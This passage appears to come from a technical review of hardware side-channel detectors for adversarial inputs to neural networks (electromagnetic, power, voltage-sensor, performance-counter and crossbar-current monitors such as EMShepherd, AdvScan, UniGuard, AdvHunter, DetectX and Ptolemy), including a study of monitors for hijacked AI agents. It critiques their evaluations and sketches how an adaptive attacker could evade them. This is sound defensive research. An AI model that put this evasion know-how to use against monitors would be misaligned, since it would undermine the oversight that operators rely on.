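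They then found that one of their two radio frequencies partly reflected changes in the laptop's processor clock speed, which made it an unreliable measure of the work being done. After they chose two better frequencies and collected new data, the monitor caught 90.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30% of background activity. In another of their datasets, the measured features carried about 18 times as much information about the round of recording as about the agent's task. Gan and colleagues concede that their method still transfers poorly to other devices or other days without recalibration.

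Drift of this kind could inflate a detector's score. If a researcher records all the benign traces first and the adversarial ones afterwards, the detector may learn to recognise the later session. The EMShepherd paper doesn't give the order of its recordings, but two of its results count against this explanation. Drift would not make attacks aimed at shirts, coats and T-shirts especially hard to detect, and it would probably have made the detector flag far more than 5.1% of the FGSM images.

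Normal behaviour is probably also much easier to define for EMShepherd than for a hijacking detector. An image classifier performs the same sequence of operations every time, and only the data change. In Gan and colleagues' hijacking tests, normal tasks varied so much that detectors trained only on normal recordings did little better than chance, so the team had to train its monitor on examples of attacks.

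### Would an adaptive attack be "extremely hard"?

Ding and colleagues list robustness among EMShepherd's advantages. They argue that an adaptive attack would be "extremely hard" because the emissions depend on the computation and its data in a complex way that nobody can write down. They did not test this claim by running an adaptive attack.

White-box access to the model lets an attacker calculate how changing a pixel affects the activations, but not how it affects the electromagnetic field above the chip. The attacker also can't see the detector's score, because the detector has no connection to the system it monitors. Hardware that does thousands of operations at once also blurs each operation's contribution to the emissions. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which recovers a model's weights from a graphics processor's emissions, confirms that parallel computation adds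 noise and makes the recovery harder.

The early layers provide a better argument for the detector than complexity does. The first segments, which come from these layers, identified the class most reliably, and an altered sandal should still resemble other sandals there. To evade the detector, the attacker has to make the activity in these layers look like the activity trousers produce, while changing the picture very little.

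But this describes a second classifier, which predicts the image's class from the chip's emissions and compares that prediction with the label. It is made of ordinary neural networks, which small perturbations can fool, though its input is noisier. An adaptive test would have to measure whether the noise and the indirect input make it harder to fool.

The attacker may not need to understand the emissions either. They depend on the values the chip computes, so an image whose activations resembled those of real trousers would produce similar emissions. The threat model already grants white-box access to the model, which is enough to target the activations. An attack described earlier evaded an output-only detector on CIFAR-10 by making an image's internal features resemble those of another class. Nobody has shown how close the resemblance would have to be to evade EMShepherd, or whether a small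 perturbation could achieve it in the early layers.

Complex emissions are also easier to model than the claim assumes. Horvath and colleagues studied the matrix-multiplication units of a graphics processor. Earlier attacks on such chips had targeted the general-purpose units and modelled the energy use of one thread at a time. Threads run in groups of 32 and often share the same weights, so the new method models the whole group's energy use, which made recovering weights more efficient. The attack required known inputs and a probe directly above the right part of the chip. It shows that outsiders can work out how a parallel chip's emissions depend on its data, although it recovered weights rather than steering emissions with an image.

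An attacker could also practise on a copy of the detector, since the board and accelerator are commercial products and EMShepherd trains on public data. Ding and colleagues present the detector as something a user could plug in beside many kinds of device, which would help defenders but also make it easier to copy.

The closest precedent is work on monitors that measure a small controller's power draw to check that it is running the right program. Experts had thought these monitors hard to fool for much the same reasons. *Hiding in Plain Sight?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested them against an attacker who knew about the monitor but had no access to it, and the attacker evaded detection in every case tested. The result doesn't transfer directly, because that attacker could rewrite the program, which allows more freedom than changing pixels slightly, and the chip was simpler than an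 accelerator. However, EMShepherd relies on the same assumption that failed in those tests.

One later paper, *SentinelAI* by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, does report an adaptive test. It combines activations, power draw and emissions, and claims that detection falls only from 97.4% to 93.5% against attackers who know the whole system. This is very weak evidence, because the preprint is unreviewed, never describes the attack and still has placeholder text in its acknowledgements. It also samples emissions at 10 kHz, 200,000 times more slowly than the 2 GHz that Ding and colleagues found sufficient. In their work on hijacked agents, Gan and colleagues didn't test malicious activity that produces the same emissions as a normal task, which they treat as an open problem.

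EMShepherd's detection rates therefore apply only to static attacks. An attacker who has never had access to similar hardware would probably find EMShepherd harder to evade than a detector that uses only activations, but one can't reasonably claim more than that.

### The same emissions can help the attacker

A probe above the chip is equally useful to an attacker who can get close enough. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) recovered a model's hidden raw scores from a microcontroller's emissions and used them to make adversarial examples without knowing the model's weights. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that cameras, drones and similar devices are often within an attacker's physical reach. The attacker may not have to touch the device. Horvath and colleagues detected a desktop graphics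 card's emissions from a metre away, through glass.

Manufacturers therefore have good reason to suppress the signal that EMShepherd needs. Mikulec and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Masking mixes random numbers into the intermediate values, shuffling changes the order of the operations, and jitter inserts random delays. Jitter might do EMShepherd little harm, because it doesn't require precise alignment in time, but masking is meant to break the link between emissions and data, which the method depends on. These protections are incomplete, and Mikulec and colleagues still recovered part of a weight from a network that used shuffling. Even so, a defender who wants to detect attacks through emissions has to leave the chip leaking information to anyone else with a probe.

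## Detection from power consumption

Measuring a chip's power draw takes much less equipment than recording its emissions. A small resistor in the supply line turns the current into a voltage. With a 10-ohm resistor, a change of 0.1 milliamps changes the voltage by 1 millivolt. *Leaky Nets* (2021), which is about stealing models from microcontrollers, used this setup and could pick out multiplications and additions as separate peaks in the power trace. A microcontroller is a small, cheap processor that does roughly one operation at a time, so its trace should be easier to interpret than that of an accelerator doing 1,600 operations at once. But the resistor measures the whole chip's current, so other units, such as serial interfaces and data converters, can affect the reading considerably.

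### How AdvScan works

Paul and Zuzak designed AdvScan for a customer who owns such a chip but can't see inside the model running on it. Before deployment, the customer records a power trace for each of about 100 benign inputs per class (101 in the experiments). A filter removes everything except a narrow band within 10 kHz of 26.25 MHz, the chip's operating frequency. One filtered trace, picked at random, becomes the template $g$ for its class. AdvScan then computes the Pearson correlation between the template and each of the other traces $a$:

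$$r(a,g)=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}.$$

The correlation is 1 if two traces have the same shape, whatever their size, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The 100 values for a class measure how much its benign traces normally differ from the template.

Once the device is in use, AdvScan records one power trace per input, filters it and correlates it with the template for the class the model predicted. It then uses a t-test to compare this correlation with the 100 benign values, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below $10^{-5}$. Unlike many detectors that use activations, AdvScan needs no adversarial examples for training.

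The filter is needed because the raw difference is small. Paul and Zuzak compared a benign CIFAR-10 image with a PGD example that had received the same label, and the two unfiltered traces looked almost identical. Averaging 150 traces of each kind revealed a difference, but an attacker usually submits an input only once. After filtering, even single traces differed visibly.

The filter passes a band only 20 kHz wide. With an external converter taking 105 million samples a second, a trace of 5,000 samples lasts 48 microseconds, which is too short to separate frequencies less than about 21 kHz apart. The filtered trace must therefore be close to a single sine wave. Pearson correlation ignores the wave's overall amplitude, so the comparison depends mainly on the wave's timing and on slow changes in its amplitude. It is unclear why an adversarial input would reliably change either.

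### The reported results

Paul and Zuzak ran three small models on two microcontrollers, the STM32F303RC and the STM32L562RE. They generated adversarial inputs using FGSM and PGD, with changes of 0.01 to 0.1 per input value, and the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ forms of C&W.

| Data | Model | Inputs per chip | Missed on STM32F303RC | Missed on STM32L562RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two convolutional layers and a final layer | 46,000 | 4 | 2 |
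| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 46,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Speech Commands (spoken keywords) | DS-CNN | 67,200 | 15 | 9 |

Over 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial examples and flagged no benign inputs. Paul and Zuzak don't say how many of the inputs were benign, so readers can't calculate the exact detection rate or tell how precisely they measured the false positive rate. Zero false alarms in 1,000 benign inputs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, and zero in 100,000 with a rate of up to 0.003%. It's also unclear whether the totals include altered inputs that failed to fool the model. Some probably did, since changing each pixel of an MNIST digit by 1% of its range seldom changes the model's prediction.

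Detection on the chip itself takes about 2.6 milliseconds, with about 1 millisecond spent running the model and recording the trace and 1.65 spent processing the trace. The device can withhold its output until AdvScan accepts the trace, or it can release the output immediately and risk acting on an adversarial input before the alarm. If a second chip does the analysis, Paul and Zuzak estimate a total of 12.6 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 milliseconds over the slowest.

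However, the 2.6 milliseconds and the 40 misses may not come from the same set-up. The chips' own converters take a little over 5 million samples a second, about a tenth of the rate needed to capture a 26.25 MHz signal faithfully. Paul and Zuzak don't explain how the filter works on recordings made at that rate, or which converter they used for the 318,400 inputs.

The model's reported running time of 0.96 milliseconds is also puzzling, because it amounts to only about 25,000 clock cycles and the first layer of a standard ResNet-20 alone needs more than 440,000 multiplications. The figure is presumably for the MNIST model or for part of a run. A larger model would increase the total time, but AdvScan's processing would still add only 1.65 milliseconds.

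### The t-test does not fit the results

A one-sample t-test asks whether the average of a sample differs from some given value. In Paul and Zuzak's description, the sample is the 100 benign correlations, with average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, and the given value is the new input's correlation:

$$t=\frac{\bar r-r_{\text{new}}}{s/\sqrt{100}}.$$

With 100 traces, the p-value falls below $10^{-5}$ when $|t|$ exceeds 4.66. Because the formula divides $s$ by 10, this happens when the new correlation is more than 0.466 standard deviations from the average. But $s/10$ is the uncertainty in the average of 100 traces, while the correlation for a single benign trace varies by the full $s$. If the correlations are normally distributed, the test would flag about 64% of benign inputs.

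Suppose benign correlations for one class average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The test then accepts only values between about 0.891 and 0.909, so a benign input at 0.88, just one standard deviation below average, gives $t=10$ and raises an alarm. More calibration data would increase false alarms, because it makes the estimated average more precise without reducing the variation between single traces. With 1,000 benign traces per class, the test would flag about 89% of benign inputs.

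The reported results rule this version out. If each benign input had a 64% chance of being flagged, the chance that even 20 of them would all pass would be roughly one in a billion. The implementation therefore probably differs from the text. The text contains at least one mistake, since the inequality signs in its formal statement of the hypotheses are reversed.

The software may instead treat the new correlation as a single draw from the benign distribution:

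$$t=\frac{r_{\text{new}}-\bar r}{s\sqrt{1+1/100}}.$$

In this version, an input triggers an alarm only if it is about 4.7 standard deviations from the average, which in the example means a correlation below 0.806. Only about one benign input in 100,000 would trigger an alarm by chance, so seeing no false alarms would not be surprising.

But this version makes the detection rate harder to explain. If adversarial traces vary as much as benign ones, their average correlation would have to be about eight standard deviations from the benign average for so few to go undetected. Paul and Zuzak describe the gap between their filtered example traces as small and the separation as "not perfect". Other examples may be easier to separate, but the published description is not clear enough to tell which test produced the numbers.

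A threshold of $10^{-5}$ also relies on the far tail of the distribution being normal. Paul and Zuzak ran a standard normality test on the 100 correlations for each class and found no significant departure. That is reasonable evidence that the middle of the distribution is normal, but 100 values provide almost no evidence about events that should happen once in 100,000.

### What the final layer reveals

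AdvScan records power consumption only while the model's last layer runs. Paul and Zuzak chose that layer because it gave the lowest p-values of any layer when they ran one PGD example for each of two models. Ding and colleagues, however, had found that early layers identified the class best in their electromagnetic traces. The two findings could both be right, because the chips are very different.

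The last layer multiplies the final hidden features by a table of weights to produce the class scores, so its power trace may be largely a noisy copy of those scores. A customer who sees only the label could still use the trace to learn something about the scores. However, an attacker who made the scores look ordinary might evade AdvScan without considering the power draw.

The attacks in the test fit this explanation. Paul and Zuzak's version of C&W sets $\kappa$ to zero, so a simple confidence threshold should catch its examples, and PGD tends to give the winning class an abnormally large lead. A detector that uses the scores might have done equally well on the same inputs, but Paul and Zuzak didn't test one.

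To support the idea that adversarial inputs cause abnormal activations, the paper cites a method for finding back doors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. It also reports an experiment in which MNIST zeros were altered so that the model classified them as sixes. For all three attacks, the ten values in the last layer were far from their average for genuine zeros. Power draw was also unusual for the altered digits with large distances from that average.

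But a genuine six would be just as far from the average zero, because the model scores it high for "six" and low for "zero". The measurement therefore mostly shows that the attack changed the label. Since AdvScan is class-conditional, the relevant comparison is between altered zeros and real sixes.

The power measurement in that experiment is better designed, because it compares each altered zero with the template for sixes. But the benign inputs are zeros compared with the template for zeros, so this measurement also lacks real sixes. The description also suggests that the benign traces came from repeated runs of just two images, one per class. If so, they would vary less than traces from many different digits, making the separation look cleaner than it is.

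### An attacker who only weakens the attack

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows how AdvScan works and can see its p-values and threshold. The attacker starts with a strong perturbation and keeps weakening it until AdvScan stops raising the alarm. They then check whether the model still gives a wrong answer. In 500 runs for each attack, it never did: by the time an input escaped detection, the model had gone back to the correct label. (One sentence in the paper gives 20,500 runs, apparently a misprint.)

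All the runs for a dataset started from one image, so they provide little information about other images. The attacker was also much less capable than the stated knowledge implies, because every candidate was an ordinary FGSM, PGD or C&W example made against the model alone. The attacker didn't search for an input whose power draw resembled that of the wrong class. The test shows that the detector catches weaker static attacks, but it doesn't include an adaptive attack.

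Paul and Zuzak could have run a stricter test within their threat model, since a vendor who attacks can work out every value in the last layer. They didn't test whether an image whose last-layer values looked like those of a genuine member of the wrong class would also have a normal power trace. Han and colleagues found that attackers could evade physical side-channel monitors of control programs, so a power-based detector might also miss such an image.

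### UniGuard and voltage sensors inside the chip

*UniGuard*, by Yan, Qiu and Zhang, uses a sensor built into the chip instead of an attached resistor. The chip was an FPGA running an Nvidia accelerator design. The sensor sends a clock signal down a chain of logic elements and records how far it gets in a fixed time. When the accelerator draws more power, the supply voltage dips and the elements slow down, so the signal travels less far. The sensor uses less than 0.5% of the chip's logic and about 4% of its power.

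A neural network then classifies each trace as benign, adversarial, a back door, or model extraction, in which someone queries the model to copy it. Unlike AdvScan, UniGuard trains on traces recorded during attacks. Each detection takes 0.14 seconds, many times longer than AdvScan takes on its microcontrollers.

The headline accuracy of 94.0% comes from MNIST after merging two of the categories. The table shows the effect on adversarial inputs.

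| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs recognised as such | 68.6% | 88.5% |
| False positive rate for that category | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Accuracy with adversarial and extraction merged | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| False positive rate for the merged category | 4.1% | 4.3% |

Yan and colleagues merge the adversarial and extraction categories because some extraction attacks send adversarial examples as queries, which makes the two impossible to tell apart. Merging them is reasonable for an operator who only wants an alarm. Many of the training attacks were crude, however. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, as in the adaptive test described below, FGSM could change each one by 0.5, enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. The detector recognised only 62.6% of adversarial and extraction inputs from attacks it hadn't trained on, including DeepFool.

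UniGuard's adaptive test went further than AdvScan's because the attack optimised against the power detector. The attacker didn't know the detector's parameters but could see its score for each trace. Even after tens of thousands of queries, the attack almost never succeeded. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to measurement noise, which makes it hard for the attacker to tell whether a small change to the image has helped.

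However, the test limited any further change to the image to 1/255, whereas the original FGSM attack could change each pixel by half its range. This left the attacker hardly any room to correct the trace. The attack may have failed more because of the limits on the search than because of the detector's strength, as in the early tests of local intrinsic dimensionality.

Sensors like UniGuard's can also help attackers. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) uses on-chip voltage sensors to detect hardware faults and inputs unlike the training data while a model is running. It also reconstructs private images and audio from the same kind of measurement, and this works across different boards and operating conditions. Yan and colleagues point out that only the defender can read UniGuard's sensor, but on an FPGA shared by several customers,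 another customer may be able to build their own sensor.

Meyers also found that training can strengthen the link between a model's computation and its power draw enough for an observer to recover the output labels. He presents this as an attack, but a cooperative vendor could conceivably use the same technique to make adversarial inputs easier to detect. This would also reveal more to other observers.

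### Drift, ageing and the position of the sensor

AdvScan flags any unusual power trace, so it can't distinguish an attack from a failing component, a model update or an ageing chip. Paul and Zuzak recommend recalibrating it from time to time. How soon drift becomes a problem depends on which version of the t-test AdvScan uses. With the more plausible version, a shift of two standard deviations in the average correlation would raise the false positive rate to about 0.4%, and a shift of three to about 5%.

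Recalibrating a ten-class model requires recording about 1,000 benign inputs. Paul and Zuzak took theirs from the training data, which the customer of a secret model may not have. The customer could use other images if they were sure nobody had tampered with them. Any change of chip or model also requires a new calibration. The good results on the second microcontroller show that the method works on another type of chip, but not that templates recorded on one chip work on another.

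The experiments also used a trigger signal to mark where the last layer begins and ends. A customer who isn't allowed to modify the model would have to find that part of the trace by its shape. Paul and Zuzak cite a method for doing this but didn't test AdvScan with it. Any misalignment could lower the correlation between a benign trace and its template.

UniGuard's accuracy depends on where the sensor is on the chip. When Yan and colleagues moved the sensor to three other positions, accuracy across the four categories fell to between 41% and 48%. Adding a few traces from the new positions to the training data raised it to 91% in one position, but only to 70% and 75% in the other two.

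### Readings from the board's own power meter

Many computers already report their power draw, so the customer might not need to add a resistor or a sensor. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust tested whether such readings are good enough to detect adversarial inputs. Their model ran on a small computer of the kind used in drones and marked ships in satellite images. A built-in tool reported power, processor load, memory use and temperature every 10 milliseconds.

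At first they processed the images one attack at a time, and the readings changed as the processor warmed up and the memory filled. They then alternated clean and altered images to keep a detector from learning this drift. Paul and Zuzak don't describe the order of their recordings, so drift may have affected the AdvScan results.

When Bouhlal and Brust interleaved clean and altered images, power readings distinguished them no better than chance. They used 10,000 clean images and 10,000 altered ones for each kind of change, and the ROC-AUC was always between 0.48 and 0.51. Statistics computed directly from the image, such as its texture and frequencies, reached 1.00 every time. Most of the changes were noise, blur or altered colours rather than adversarial examples, but the results were the same for FGSM and PGD. Neither attack was designed to keep the image statistics normal.

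Bouhlal and Brust suspect that background activity drowned out a very weak signal, since the tool measures the whole computer, not just the model. They also describe an earlier study in which Zoppi and Ceccarelli used a graphics processor's own monitoring data and reached 80–90% accuracy for some attacks on MNIST, but only 65–70% on colour photographs. Coarse readings can therefore carry some information in favourable cases. AdvScan's external converter would take about a million samples in the 10 milliseconds between two readings on the Jetson.

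## Performance counters and detectors built into the chip

The power meter on the Jetson board measured the whole computer's power use, and Bouhlal and Brust suggested that a tool confined to the model's own process might do better. Most modern processors already contain such a tool, the hardware performance counter. It is a register that counts one kind of event inside the processor, such as a branch or a cache miss (when data isn't in the small, fast memory where the processor looks first). In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) report that one AMD design has 130 countable events but can count only six at once, and one Intel design has 196 but can count only four, so the defender has to choose which events to count.

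Performance counters are easy to record. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, recorded them while a network classified MNIST digits. They used perf, a standard Linux tool that needs administrator rights but doesn't slow the program down. A defender who runs somebody else's sealed model on their own computer can do the same without attaching anything to the chip.

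### Why a count might depend on the image

Unlike power draw, an event count usually changes only if the program takes a different path or uses memory differently. An ordinary matrix multiplication follows the same path and reads the same weights in the same order whatever the image contains. Any difference in event counts between two images therefore has to come from parts of the software whose path or memory use depends on the values being processed.

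Some software skips neurons whose output is zero. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each with 256 outgoing weights of 4 bytes. The weights of one active neuron fill 16 cache lines, the 64-byte blocks in which a typical processor moves data. If a real photo of a dog activates 400 neurons and an altered photo of a cat that the model labels "dog" activates 430, the processor must load 480 more cache lines for the altered photo, and some of those loads will miss the cache.

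Branch behaviour can also differ between images. Code that picks the largest of four neighbouring values makes comparisons whose results depend on the image. The processor predicts each result, and a counter can record how often the prediction is wrong.

But a counter records only how many events happened. If the altered cat activated a different set of 400 neurons, the number of cache misses might hardly change, while a detector that reads activations could detect the difference.

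### AdvHunter

Alam and Maniatakos (2024), in *AdvHunter*, built a detector on these counts for a defender who gets only a label from the model. It looks for unusual numbers of events such as cache misses and branches. The detector is class-conditional, and it describes the benign counts $h$ for each class $c$ with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves:

$$p_c(h)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2).$$

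An input is suspicious if its count is improbable under the mixture for its predicted label.

A single bell curve would miss some anomalies. Suppose dark photos of dogs cause about 52,000 cache misses and bright ones about 55,000, each with a standard deviation of 300. One curve fitted to all the photos would peak at 53,500, a count that almost no real dog photo causes. Under a mixture of two curves, that count would be very unusual, since it is five standard deviations from both means.

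Bouhlal and Brust report that AdvHunter's best detection accuracy using cache misses was 99.25%. If that figure is the share of inputs classified correctly in a test with equal numbers of benign and adversarial inputs, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1.5%. At 1.5%, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

An earlier test by Derasari and colleagues (2020), which Bouhlal and Brust also describe, found no reliable difference in processor counts between normal images and FGSM examples with $\varepsilon=0.01$. Some counts differed by about 1%, but not consistently. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the software, the attacks and the size of the perturbations can all affect the counts. AdvHunter's separate model for each class may also matter, since ordinary differences between classes could easily hide a 1% change. So a defender can't assume that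 AdvHunter's best result will hold on another computer.

The results from graphics processors mentioned earlier vary just as much. Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, tested 14 attacks on 12 models, and detection accuracy ranged from above 90% to below 60%. They blame the low accuracy on the 30-millisecond sampling interval, which was often too long. In an earlier study, adversarial attacks caused spikes in memory use, but in their experiments it stayed constant.

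### Noise from the rest of the computer

Other programs share the processor's caches. If one of them evicts the model's weights shortly before a run, the processor has to fetch them again, and cache misses rise whatever the image shows. The operating system may also interrupt the model or move it to another core with different data in its cache.

In the example above, the suspicious image was 1,500 misses, or five standard deviations, away from each group of dogs. If activity elsewhere on the computer adds random variation with a standard deviation of 900, the total standard deviation rises to about 950, and the same image is only 1.6 standard deviations away. The defender could run the model nine times on the image and average the counts, which would cut the added noise to 300 and raise the distance to 3.5. But each classification would take nine times as much computation, and averaging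 wouldn't help if another program affected all nine runs in the same way.

Counting more events than the chip has registers introduces a different error, because the registers have to switch between events and the software estimates the counts missed in between. The estimates may be good enough for a program that runs for hours, but a small classifier can finish in milliseconds, which may be too short for them to be accurate.

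### A warning from malware detection

Researchers have argued for longer about whether counters can detect malware. Demme and colleagues (2013) tested small sets of variants within malware families on Android and Linux, and concluded in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* that counters could. Many similar detectors followed, and Zhou and colleagues tested the idea again with 962 malicious and 962 benign programs.

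| Classifier | F1 in one test | F1 over 1,000 rounds of cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% |
| AdaBoost | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 14.3% | 9.9% |

Cross-validation repeats the test with different divisions of the programs into training and test sets. The neural network's F1 score fell by more than half under cross-validation, so a researcher who tested it only once could have published a misleading score.

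False alarms consistently made up more than 20% of all alarms, even though half of the programs were malicious. For a detector that catches 80% of malware in such a test, this implies a false positive rate of at least 20%. Zhou and colleagues estimate that such a detector would flag 264 programs in a standard installation of Windows 7. They also added ransomware to Notepad++, a text editor, and none of their classifiers detected the combination, even after training on both parts separately.

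Zhou and colleagues found several reasons for the better results in earlier work. Some studies had trained and tested on different recordings of the same programs, so a detector could score well by recognizing programs it had already seen. An adversarial-input detector has the same problem if recordings of one image appear in both the training and test sets. Other studies had run their programs in virtual machines, as most cloud services do. When Zhou and colleagues ran two benchmark programs with and without a virtual machine on the same computer, the counts didn't match for any event, and for most events they were only weakly correlated.

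Their more basic objection is that malicious intent doesn't show up in the hardware's behavior. Ransomware and a careful user both encrypt files, and the only difference is who holds the key. Similarly, a counter can show that the computation on an image was unusual but not that somebody tampered with the image, since an unaltered photo of a dog from a strange angle might also produce an unusual count.

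The comparison with malware is partly unfair to AdvHunter, because a malware detector has to recognise thousands of different programs, whereas an image classifier runs the same program every time. But ransomware behaves quite differently from a text editor, while an adversarial image may change only a few hundred events in an otherwise identical computation.

Zhou and colleagues wrote in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021) that many later researchers had avoided these mistakes. But the problem also affects detectors for attacks that steal secrets by manipulating the cache, even though cache counters should be well suited to catching them. *SoK* (2024), a review of these detectors, concludes that most of their promising results are unlikely to hold in realistic use.

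Building the detector into the chip introduces another risk, because its circuits can fail. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in malware detectors that use counters. In a decision tree reading four counters, the worst single fault reduced the detection rate from 97.0% to 36.9%. The 97.0% does not estimate the detection rate for programs the detector has never seen. About half of the possible faults barely changed the detection rate or the false positive rate, so an operator watching the alarms would not notice them. A detector for adversarial inputs could fail in the same way while the model kept returning labels as usual.

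### SAMURAI and counters for neural networks

Ordinary counters were not designed for neural networks. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes adding counters to AI chips to record the network's own activity. The proposed system, SAMURAI, would record the number of zeros in a layer, their share of its values (the sparsity), and the average, lowest and highest activation. It would also record the number of arithmetic operations, the throughput and the entropy, which measures how evenly a quantity is spread over its possible values.

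If a layer's outputs are (0, 0, 2.1, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 1.2), for example, the counters would record five zeros, a sparsity of 62.5%, an average of 0.5 and a maximum of 2.1. The number of operations is probably less useful, because a dense network performs the same number for every image unless the chip skips zeros. If it does, the number largely duplicates the sparsity measurement.

A trained classifier then decides from these measurements whether the input is adversarial. Rahaman and colleagues report accuracy of up to 97% in their summary and up to 98% in their detailed results. If half the inputs were benign and half adversarial, the false positive rate could be as high as 6% at 97% accuracy.

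The proposed counters would be part of the chip, but the paper's algorithms collect the measurements with software hooks, functions that copy a layer's values whenever it finishes. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence about activation statistics than about a physical counter. They don't show whether a circuit could collect the same values at full speed, or how precisely it would have to store them.

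The classifier also trains on adversarial examples, and the test attack is DeepFool. Like C&W with $\kappa=0$, DeepFool stops near the class boundary, where the top two classes nearly tie, so a confidence threshold should catch many of its examples. SAMURAI may partly be detecting this near-tie through the last layer's activations. An attack that aims for high confidence would be a harder test.

In Bouhlal and Brust's tests on a ship detector, apparent evidence for an auxiliary signal came mostly from the model's outputs. Besides the board's power readings, they tested a group of "profiling" measurements that combined the time each operation took with statistics of the model's output. The group distinguished PGD examples from clean images with a ROC-AUC of 0.89 and FGSM examples with 0.71, but the timings added little.

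### DetectX and the current in a crossbar

Moitra and Panda (2021), in *DetectX*, take the signal from the circuit that does the multiplication. They designed their detector for a memristive crossbar, a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing. Each device stores a weight as its conductance $G_{ij}$. When the chip applies the inputs as voltages $v_i$ to the rows, a current of $G_{ij}v_i$ flows through each device, and the currents in a column add up:

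$$I_j=\sum_i G_{ij}v_i.$$

Each column thus computes a weighted sum without any digital arithmetic. DetectX adds up the sizes of the column currents in the first layer:

$$\mathrm{SoI}=\sum_j |I_j|.$$

This sum of currents tends to be higher for adversarial images because the perturbation adds to the activity. In an ordinary network, however, the values for clean and adversarial images overlap too much for reliable detection, because natural differences in brightness and contrast affect the sum much more than a small perturbation does.

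Moitra and Panda therefore train the network to widen the gap. They make PGD examples against an existing network and retrain it on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, with the loss

$$\big(\mathrm{SoI}(x)-\lambda\big)^2,\qquad \lambda=\begin{cases}\lambda_c & \text{for a clean image}\\ \lambda_a & \text{for an adversarial image,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the larger target. In a second phase, they freeze the first layer and train the rest of the network on adversarial examples, so that it has a better chance of correctly labelling those that the detector misses. During use, a lookup table converts the sum of currents into the probability that the image is clean. All this requires control over the model's training, which AdvHunter's defender doesn't have.

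DetectX reached a ROC-AUC above 0.95 for strong attacks and used 10 to 25 times less energy than earlier detectors. Moitra and Panda illustrate the gap in current between clean and adversarial inputs with training examples that could change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A smaller perturbation should raise the current less, so detection would depend more on the second phase of training.

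The crossbar was simulated in Neurosim, which includes rounding errors and random variation in the stored conductances, but not changes in temperature and supply voltage or differences between individual devices. These omissions matter because the detector depends on the absolute size of a current. If heat raised every current by a few per cent, clean images would move towards the adversarial range, and the lookup table would need recalibrating.

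Moitra and Panda describe DetectX as immune to "dynamic" attacks. In their definition, a dynamic attack uses the loss functions of both the main network and a detector that is itself a neural network. They argue that DetectX is more robust because it contains no such network. But an attacker doesn't need one, because the sum of currents is a simple function of the image. With first-layer weights $w_j$, it is proportional to $\sum_j|w_j\cdot x|$, and its gradient is

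$$\sum_j \mathrm{sign}(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j,$$

except where a column's output is exactly zero. Anyone with white-box access to the model can compute this more easily than the gradient of a neural detector.

A single total can also hide large changes. Suppose two columns give 3 and −4, so the sum of their sizes is 7. If a perturbation changes them to 3.5 and −4.5, the sum rises to 8. If it changes them to 3.5 and −3.5, each column has moved just as far but the sum is still 7. In the linear example discussed earlier, keeping one signal constant barely hindered the attacker unless that signal was closely aligned with the evidence for the class. Training may have strengthened the alignment here, but measuring by how much would require a test in which the attacker optimised against the current.

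### Ptolemy and the path through a network

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) keeps much more detail than a total. It treats a network like an ordinary program, in which an input follows a particular path through the code, and identifies the neurons that contributed most to the answer.

The basic version of Ptolemy works backwards from the predicted class. It ranks the terms that sum to that class's score and keeps the smallest set of neurons that supplies at least a fraction $\theta$ of it. For example, if the score is 10, the two largest terms are 4 and 2, and $\theta=0.5$, Ptolemy keeps those two neurons because they supply 6. It then does the same for each of those neurons, layer by layer, back to the input. This gives the image's activation path $P(x)$, stored as one bit per neuron.

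Before deployment, Ptolemy merges the paths of correctly classified training images into a class path $P_c$, which includes every neuron that was important for at least one of them. About 100 images are enough before the class path stops growing much. The detector then measures how much of a new image's path lies inside the class path for its label:

$$S=\frac{\|P(x)\,\&\,P_c\|_1}{\|P(x)\|_1},$$

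where & keeps the neurons that both paths share and $\|\cdot\|_1$ counts them. If an image labelled "dog" has 200 important neurons and 190 of them are in the dog path, the similarity is 0.95. For an altered cat with only 140 in the dog path, it is 0.70. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses the similarity to decide whether to raise an alarm.

The basic version averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.94 against five static attacks on AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers. In software, it added about 15 times the model's own running time on AlexNet and 51 times on the deeper ResNet50. Gan, Qiu and colleagues therefore designed extra circuits for a neural-network accelerator, which increase its area by 5.2%, and developed faster ways to find the path.

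| Version | Running time on AlexNet | Running time on ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, by share of the total | × 12.3 | × 195.4 |
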